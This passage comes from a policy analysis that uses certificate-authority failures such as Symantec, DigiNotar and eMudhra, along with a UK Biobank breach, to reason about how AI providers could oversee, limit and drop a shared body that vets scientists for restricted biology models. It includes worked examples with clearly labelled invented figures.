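Symantec's audits did not lead to lasting repairs. Those for the year to November 2015 reported that it had failed to review application and system logs. Symantec told Mozilla that it had fixed this in January 2016, yet it did not review the logs of the warnings that CrossCert overrode from October that year. The auditors may have meant other logs, but a thorough fix would have covered these too.

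Symantec also learned that three of its four partners had issued extended-validation certificates between January 2014 and February 2015 without the required audits. It rechecked the information in the certificates but did not tell Mozilla at the time, and apparently left the partners able to issue more. Mozilla later concluded that only luck had kept CrossCert's failures from recurring at the other partners.

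A strict written policy may do little to shorten such neglect. Serrano and colleagues quote a policy in which Google compared a bad certificate authority to a police officer who covers up a crime. Google promised a "strong and swift" reaction, regardless of collateral damage. But it spent months negotiating over Symantec and then gave Symantec's customers more than a year to switch, largely to limit that damage. Serrano and colleagues also found repeat offenders that browser makers still trusted. AI providers might announce equally strict rules for a vetting body and find them just as hard to apply once thousands of scientists depended on it.

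At UK Biobank, too, an outsider raised the alarm. The organisation was already paying a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but it learned of the listings from an unnamed researcher's email. It also knew it needed a better check on what researchers removed. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and the health service not to put family doctors' records on the platform until such a check was in place. It was still buying the software when the breach was discovered. Its oversight committee admitted that UK Biobank had been too slow in policing how researchers used the data.

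The forecast that neglect will be the most common failure deserves fairly high confidence because it draws on hundreds of incidents. The forecast that it will last for years deserves moderate confidence because it depends on how hard the body is to replace. The forecast that outsiders will discover the neglect is the weakest. Andrew Ayer found CrossCert's certificates in public logs, but a vetting body would probably keep its records private to protect scientists. Outsiders might then find nothing, and the neglect could last even longer than Symantec's. A body that found most of its own faults within months and published them would be good evidence against the whole forecast.

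### A worked example with invented figures

An example with invented figures for the vetting body shows how these failures could add up. The body covers 10,000 scientists, and five AI providers accept its credentials. Forty delegated vetters check the applicants, so each is responsible for 250 scientists.

Each of the 40 vetters has a 1% chance per year that someone steals an account that can approve applicants. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Over five years, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The body should therefore expect a stolen vetter account at some point, even though each vetter would average only one theft per century.

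At DigiNotar, 50 days passed between the first false certificate and the revocation of the one used against Google's users. One false credential opens all five services, so the same delay would give an impostor 250 service-days of access (five services for 50 days each). Nine false credentials, the number of certificates Comodo's attacker ordered, would give 2,250 service-days.

If the body could no longer trust its records, it would have to vet everyone again. At two hours each, vetting 10,000 scientists would take 20,000 hours, or about 33 weeks for twenty staff who each spent 30 hours a week on it. If the body readmitted scientists steadily as it checked them, they would wait about 17 weeks on average and together lose about 3,200 years of access to the restricted models.

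If the body could trust its records and knew which vetter had lost control of an account, it would have to recheck only that vetter's 250 scientists. This would take 500 hours, or less than a week, and the other 9,750 scientists could carry on working.

### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the starting case, every stolen account produces at least one false credential, and the body cannot trust its records afterwards.

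| Change | Chance per year of a false credential from a stolen account | Service-days per false credential | Time to recheck scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 250 | 33 weeks |
| 10 vetters instead of 40 | 10% | 250 | 33 weeks |
| A second check that makes 90% of thefts fail | 4% | 250 | 33 weeks |
| Each credential covers one project at one provider | 33% | 50 | 33 weeks |
| Records that an intruder cannot alter | 33% | 250 | Less than 1 week |

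Having fewer vetters makes the theft of a vetter's account less likely but more disruptive. With ten vetters, each would be responsible for 1,000 scientists, and rechecking one vetter's scientists would take more than three weeks instead of less than one. In both arrangements, an average of 100 scientists a year would have a vetter who loses control of an account. Fewer vetters would also know fewer applicants personally, and that knowledge is the main reason to delegate.

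A second check reduces the chance of a false credential the most. For example, the vetting body's own staff could review each approval before the body signs it. Comodo's new controls stopped an intruder who had got into a second reseller's account, so a stolen account is not always enough to obtain a false certificate. But one failed attempt is too little evidence to put a figure like 90% on the reduction.

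The benefit would shrink if a thief could keep trying. If the second check caught 90% of false applications and the thief submitted ten, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The body would therefore need to freeze a vetter's account as soon as one of its approvals looked false. At half an hour per scientist, the check would also occupy the 20 staff for more than eight weeks every year, even when nothing went wrong.

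Restricting a credential to one project limits what a thief gains, though it does not make theft less likely. If each project used only one provider, exposure would fall from 250 service-days to 50. It would also add paperwork. If every scientist had two projects and each needed its own two-hour review, rechecking everyone would take 67 weeks. Approval by project can also help trace a breach. UK Biobank approves researchers for particular projects, and its analysts could match the data in the first listing to one project at Second Xiangya Hospital.

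Trustworthy records make the largest difference to honest scientists, though they don't affect how often thefts occur or how long each false credential works. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommended keeping logs on a separate server behind a gateway that lets data through only one way. The signing system could then add entries, but an intruder there could not change earlier ones. This would not help if false entries went in as ordinary approvals from a trusted vetter.

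The least certain figure is the 1% chance of a theft. If it were 0.1%, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 4%, and if it were 5%, about 87%. The cases don't show which figure is closest. The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent. If all 40 vetters used the same login software, one flaw could expose all of them at once, so thefts would come less often but in much larger groups.

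### What the providers' own monitoring would change

The 50-day delay is the part of the example most likely to be wrong, because AI providers can watch how people use their models. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance per day of noticing an impostor. A single provider would take 50 days on average to notice. If the impostor used all five services, and the providers watched independently and warned one another at once, the average would fall to about ten days.

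An impostor who used only one service would not face this combined scrutiny. Providers might also be unable to judge what they saw, as Anthropic was with the bird flu researcher. Misuse could therefore still go undetected for a long time, though this is less likely than it was with DigiNotar's certificates.

Monitoring also makes a general lockout less likely. Each provider would have its own record of the credentials it had accepted. If the vetting body still had a reliable list of completed reviews, providers could check their records against it and reject any credential without a review. If the body had lost that list, providers could still let scientists with a long and consistent history keep working while the body rechecked the rest. If they could do this for 80% of the 10,000 scientists, the 20 staff could recheck the other 2,000 in about seven weeks instead of 33.

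Providers would be much less likely to notice neglect. Most customers of Symantec's partners were real organisations that used their certificates normally, so watching their websites would not have revealed that nobody had checked these customers properly. Likewise, a real vaccine researcher would send the same requests whether or not the vetter had telephoned the laboratory. Providers would see a problem only when someone exploited the missing check, so monitoring weakens the Symantec forecast less than the others.

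## How could AI providers drop a vetting body without locking scientists out?

In the worked example, a vetting body that could no longer trust its records needed 33 weeks to recheck its scientists. If dropping the body would require that much rechecking, AI providers may keep accepting its credentials long after they have lost confidence in it. Browser makers had this problem with Symantec. Since 2024 they have used a less disruptive method, in which the browser keeps accepting certificates a careless authority has already issued but rejects those it issues after an announced date.

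### How Chrome drops a careless authority

Google used this method in 2024 on Entrust, an American authority. In *Entrust Certificate Distrust* (2024), it cited six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. It announced the decision on 27 June and eventually set the cut-off at 11 November. In 2025 Google dropped Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary for similar failures, with two months' notice. It did not accuse any of the three of letting in an attacker. Google's policy is to weigh an authority's value to Chrome's users against the risk of keeping it, and the three failed that test because they did not fix their faults.

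Customers had plenty of time to adjust, because certificates could then last up to 398 days, so one that Entrust issued on the final day could work until December 2025. CLOSURE's essay *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) reports that Entrust's removal, unlike Symantec's, caused no unexpected browser warnings.

Google used the method at least twice more in 2026. On 10 July it told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, that it would reject the company's new certificates after 30 September. Firmaprofesional had broken a rule that a root for website certificates must not also serve other purposes, and it had not answered three earlier messages from Google. According to *Firmaprofesional* (2026), the incident record on Mozilla's Bugzilla, the company arranged for a rival, DigiCert, to issue its customers' certificates and signed its own last certificate on 6 August. Another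 948 of its certificates were still valid, and Chrome could keep accepting them until they expired.

The other case was eMudhra, whose weak keys anyone could work out. Google scheduled the removal of the root above those keys for 27 October, ten days after it learned of the problem. The removal also affected honest customers. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026) reports that about 30,800 certificates under that root belonged to one group of connected customers in the United States, and that eMudhra asked browser makers for time to move them. Branscombe (2026), in *eMudhra's certificate blunder leaves enterprises with a lot of cleanup*, said the cleanup meant a huge amount of work for many US universities.

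Google treated eMudhra's other root less severely. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued under that root after 16 November but keep accepting older ones. eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its remaining keys were safe. eMudhra got at most two weeks' notice, although it had already decided to leave the business.

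### Why a cut-off date may not help after a break-in

A dropped authority could try to evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates. Chrome therefore ignores the authority's date and checks the signed timestamps that public logs provide for each certificate, at least one of which must be from before the cut-off. The authority could cheat only with a log's help, and the CLOSURE essay found no evidence that a log had ever falsified a timestamp.

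Rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date works well against neglect, because most of a careless authority's existing certificates are accurate and the aim is to prevent new mistakes. After a break-in, the false certificates already exist, so a later cut-off would leave them valid. The essay's solution is to set the cut-off just before the break-in, so that the browser rejects every certificate issued after that date.

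Browser makers can keep trusting certificates issued before a break-in only if they know when it began and have timestamps the intruder could not forge. DigiNotar's certificates had no such timestamps, so an intruder could have backdated false certificates to before the attack. eMudhra's keys had been weak since it created them, so there was no earlier safe period.

A vetting body could easily get outside timestamps for its credentials. Each time it issued one, it could send a fingerprint, a short number computed from the credential's full text, to a log run by someone else. The log would prove that the credential existed by a certain date without revealing whose it was. After a break-in, providers could keep accepting credentials logged before it began. They would need to set the cutoff earlier than the first trace investigators found, since the intruder may have been active before then.

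### How long should a credential last?

Websites are moving to certificates that expire much sooner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime in steps, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted for it, as did 25 certificate authorities. Five authorities abstained and none opposed it.

The proposal's stated reasons were that the facts in a certificate become less reliable with age and that authorities do not consistently revoke certificates on time. Browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably than they learn about revocations. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, feared that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption.

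Shorter certificate lifetimes make it quicker to drop an authority. If an authority issues certificates at a steady rate and each lasts *L* days, the share still valid *t* days after a cut-off is 1 − *t*/*L*. After 30 days, 92% of 398-day certificates would still be valid, compared with 36% of 47-day ones.

People cannot review a scientist every few weeks, the way software can renew a certificate. In the worked example, one round of reviews took 20,000 hours, so a yearly round would need about 13 full-time reviewers. A round every 47 days would take about 155,000 hours a year, or about 100 reviewers.

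Under the Forum's rules, by 2029 authorities will have to recheck who controls a domain every 10 days, but can rely on a check of the organisation behind it for 398 days. A vetting body could adopt a similar compromise by reviewing each scientist once a year but issuing credentials that last 30 days. Software would renew a credential after confirming that the scientist still worked at the same institution and that nobody had withdrawn the approval.

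Short lifetimes could also lock scientists out. A website can quickly get a certificate from another authority, but if the only vetting body stopped working, its 30-day credentials would expire in 15 days on average. Providers would need to be able to extend credentials they still trusted. The body could also leave copies of its yearly reviews with another organisation, so that a successor would not have to start again. Providers could check credentials with the body at every session, so expiry would mainly be a backup, and a lifetime of one to three months seems short enough.

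### Who decides, and in what order?

Each provider would need the right to suspend its use of the vetting body without asking the others. Browser makers already work this way, and they blocked eMudhra's weak keys on different days. One provider's suspension could alert the others without binding them.

The evidence providers need before dropping a vetting body could depend on how it failed. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, the researcher who reported eMudhra signed a short message with each of the eight private keys. Browser makers could check the signatures themselves, which explains how Chrome and Firefox could safely block the keys the same day. Neglect is rarely so easy to prove. Google's case against Entrust relied on years of public incident reports, and providers would have trouble making a similar case against a vetting body that published none. They could accept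 a body's credentials only if it publishes such reports.

The eMudhra case also shows why an early warning and a full explanation need clear, separate deadlines. On 20 October Mozilla sent the company questions and asked for a first reply within 24 hours, but eMudhra still hadn't replied three days later. It blamed intense attention from social media, investors and customers, and later argued that the industry's rules gave it 14 days to submit a full report. Firmaprofesional, by contrast, published a preliminary report three days after Google's notice and promised the full one within another 14 days.

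A vetting body would need to warn providers within 24 hours of suspecting an intrusion, the limit OpenAI sets for organisations in its biology programme. DigiNotar's attacker began intercepting mail on a large scale only a week after the company learned that someone in Iran was checking a false certificate. The body could name the affected vetters within three days and explain the causes within two weeks.

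The next decision is which credentials to stop. The table gives a possible response to four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What stops at once | Who keeps access | Who reviews scientists again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of poor checks | New credentials after an announced date | Existing holders, until their next review | A successor, as each review falls due |
| A thief used one vetter's account | That vetter's approvals since the earliest likely theft | Everyone else | The vetting body's own staff |
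| An intruder could sign credentials, but an outside log is reliable | Credentials logged since the break-in began | Holders of older credentials | A successor |
| An intruder could sign credentials, and no reliable log exists | All credentials | Scientists whom providers know from long use, with limits | A successor, using original documents |

In the last case, the scientists who kept access could continue their existing projects under stricter filters and closer monitoring, and everyone else would still have the ordinary models. Google lets companies override its cut-offs on their own computers, where the risk of trusting a dropped authority falls mostly on the company itself. AI providers should not offer universities a similar exception, because a university that kept giving access to people with suspect credentials could endanger the public.

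Providers would also need to choose the successor in advance, because a body that has lost control of its records cannot credibly recheck them alone. Mozilla objected to Symantec's plan to review its partners' files for a similar reason. The successor and the providers could then rehearse the switch. Mozilla requires certificate authorities to plan for cancelling many certificates at once, and it kept that requirement in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). D-Trust, a German authority, reported on Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, that it had practised this twice in March 2026, the second time as part of an independent audit.

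### Limiting what each vetter can approve

The essay *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* argues that browser makers can take steps before fully distrusting an authority, such as limiting the names for which it can issue certificates. In *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), the Chrome Root Program warned that it might impose this limit on Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock if they broke its rules before their removal was complete.

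A vetting body could limit its delegated vetters from the start. Suppose a university with 250 vetted scientists may approve only its own employees, and no more than five a week. A thief who controlled its account for 50 days could approve about 36 people at most. If the approval dates were reliable, the body would have to suspend only those 36 credentials, and the university's other scientists could keep working. The body could also require its own staff to approve access to the most dangerous tools, so the thief could not approve access to them.

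The limits would make a theft easier to clean up but no less likely, and one false credential might still cause harm. They would also have to be in software that the vetter could not override the way CrossCert overrode Symantec's filter.

Providers would also need to know who the vetters were. In August 2026 Google objected that the Japanese certificate authority SECOM had extended Chrome's trust to certificates run by another organisation without Google's permission, according to a company report on Mozilla's Bugzilla. A vetting body would create the same problem if it let a university hand its approval powers to an affiliated hospital or start-up without telling the providers.

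### When one provider's ban reaches the others

Providers would have to ban individuals far more often than they dropped a whole vetting body. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared exclusion list. When one company bans a person or institution for misuse, it adds the name to a list that other companies can see, much as banks share information about suspicious customers. They argue that without such a list, a banned user can move to a competitor, and companies may hesitate to ban customers they expect to lose this way. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the platform could already send a refused request to a competitor's model.

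A shared list would spread mistakes just as quickly. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of 10,000 honest scientists every year, about 50 wrong bans in total. If every provider copies the others' bans, each banned scientist loses five services instead of one, and the total rises from about 50 lost services to about 250. If the providers also caught ten real impostors that year, about five out of six people on the list would be innocent.

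Attackers could cause some wrongful bans deliberately. Someone with a scientist's stolen login could send requests about weapons until the provider banned the account. An impostor using a real virologist's name could get that virologist banned everywhere. A ban on an institution would affect even more people. Feldman and colleagues say that an institution that lost the trust of the major platforms would effectively lose access to biological AI, which they consider an incentive for careful supervision. That loss of access is also a reason to require stronger evidence for banning an institution than for banning one account.

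Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and deadlines to whoever runs the system. That would not be enough for a shared list, because a scientist could win an appeal at one company and still be blocked by the other four. A new entry on the list could instead trigger a temporary hold of, say, seven days, while each provider checked its own records. The hold would stop an impostor almost as quickly as an automatic ban, and it would then lapse at any provider that did not confirm it.

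The scientist would need to know which company made the entry and roughly why. A reviewer who worked for none of the providers could read the actual messages, which the company might not be able to publish safely, and decide by a fixed deadline. If the scientist won, the correction would have to reach every provider as fast as the ban had.

Permanent bans might be better left to governments. Feldman and colleagues describe how the United States already divides responsibility for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law bars certain people from handling them, the government runs security checks on individuals, and laboratories control daily access.

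### Does a credible threat need a second vetting body?

A vetting body may not take the threat of removal seriously if scientists have nowhere else to go. The recent certificate cases support this objection because customers had alternatives. Firmaprofesional's customers could get certificates through DigiCert within weeks, and Google could tell Entrust's customers to choose from many other authorities. If providers dropped the only vetting body, scientists it had already vetted could keep working until their next review, but new scientists could not get access.

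Adding a second body would lose part of the saving from sharing, but perhaps not most of it. In the earlier example of four providers and 1,000 institutions, one shared body cut the number of assessments from 4,000 to 1,004. If two bodies each assessed every institution, the total would be 2,008, about half the original number. If they divided the institutions equally, the total would be 1,008, but if one failed, the other would have to assess another 500 at short notice. A small standby body that held copies of the main body's reviews might be cheaper than two full ones.

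Two bodies would also give an impostor two chances. If each independently had a 5% chance of accepting the impostor, the chance that at least one did would be 9.75%. Universities might prefer the less demanding body. The bodies could tell each other whom they had refused, but this would need the same protections as a shared exclusion list.

The bodies would also have to avoid automatically endorsing each other's credentials. Sectigo had signed eMudhra's weak keys, so software could trust them through Sectigo's root as well as eMudhra's. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* warned Mac administrators that removing eMudhra's root would not stop some command-line tools from accepting the Sectigo-signed certificates. To block those certificates too, administrators had to remove a Sectigo root, which could affect unrelated websites.

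### Would competing AI providers act alone?

Google can drop a certificate authority without waiting for other browser makers. Website owners want their sites to work in Chrome, so they replace their certificates, and Chrome keeps its users. If only one AI provider rejected a vetting body's credentials, it could lose paying scientists to a competitor that still accepted them.

A provider also has reason to act, because it would be easy to blame if it ignored a known break-in and an impostor then caused harm. Competition does not always prevent a company from restricting access, since Anthropic accepted a backlash from researchers over Fable 5's crude biology filter. A provider would probably act alone if it had proof of a break-in. It would be more likely to hesitate over neglect, because the lost business would be immediate and the danger uncertain.

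Providers could reduce this hesitation by putting the conditions for suspension in their contracts with the vetting body. For example, a provider could stop accepting new credentials if the body failed to publish an incident report within 14 days. Each provider would enforce its own contract, which would reduce the legal risk of competitors agreeing to boycott a supplier. A contract alone would not guarantee action, since Google's strict written policy did not prevent long negotiations over Symantec. Providers would be most likely to carry out a threat that did little harm to honest scientists, such as refusing new credentials while still accepting existing ones.
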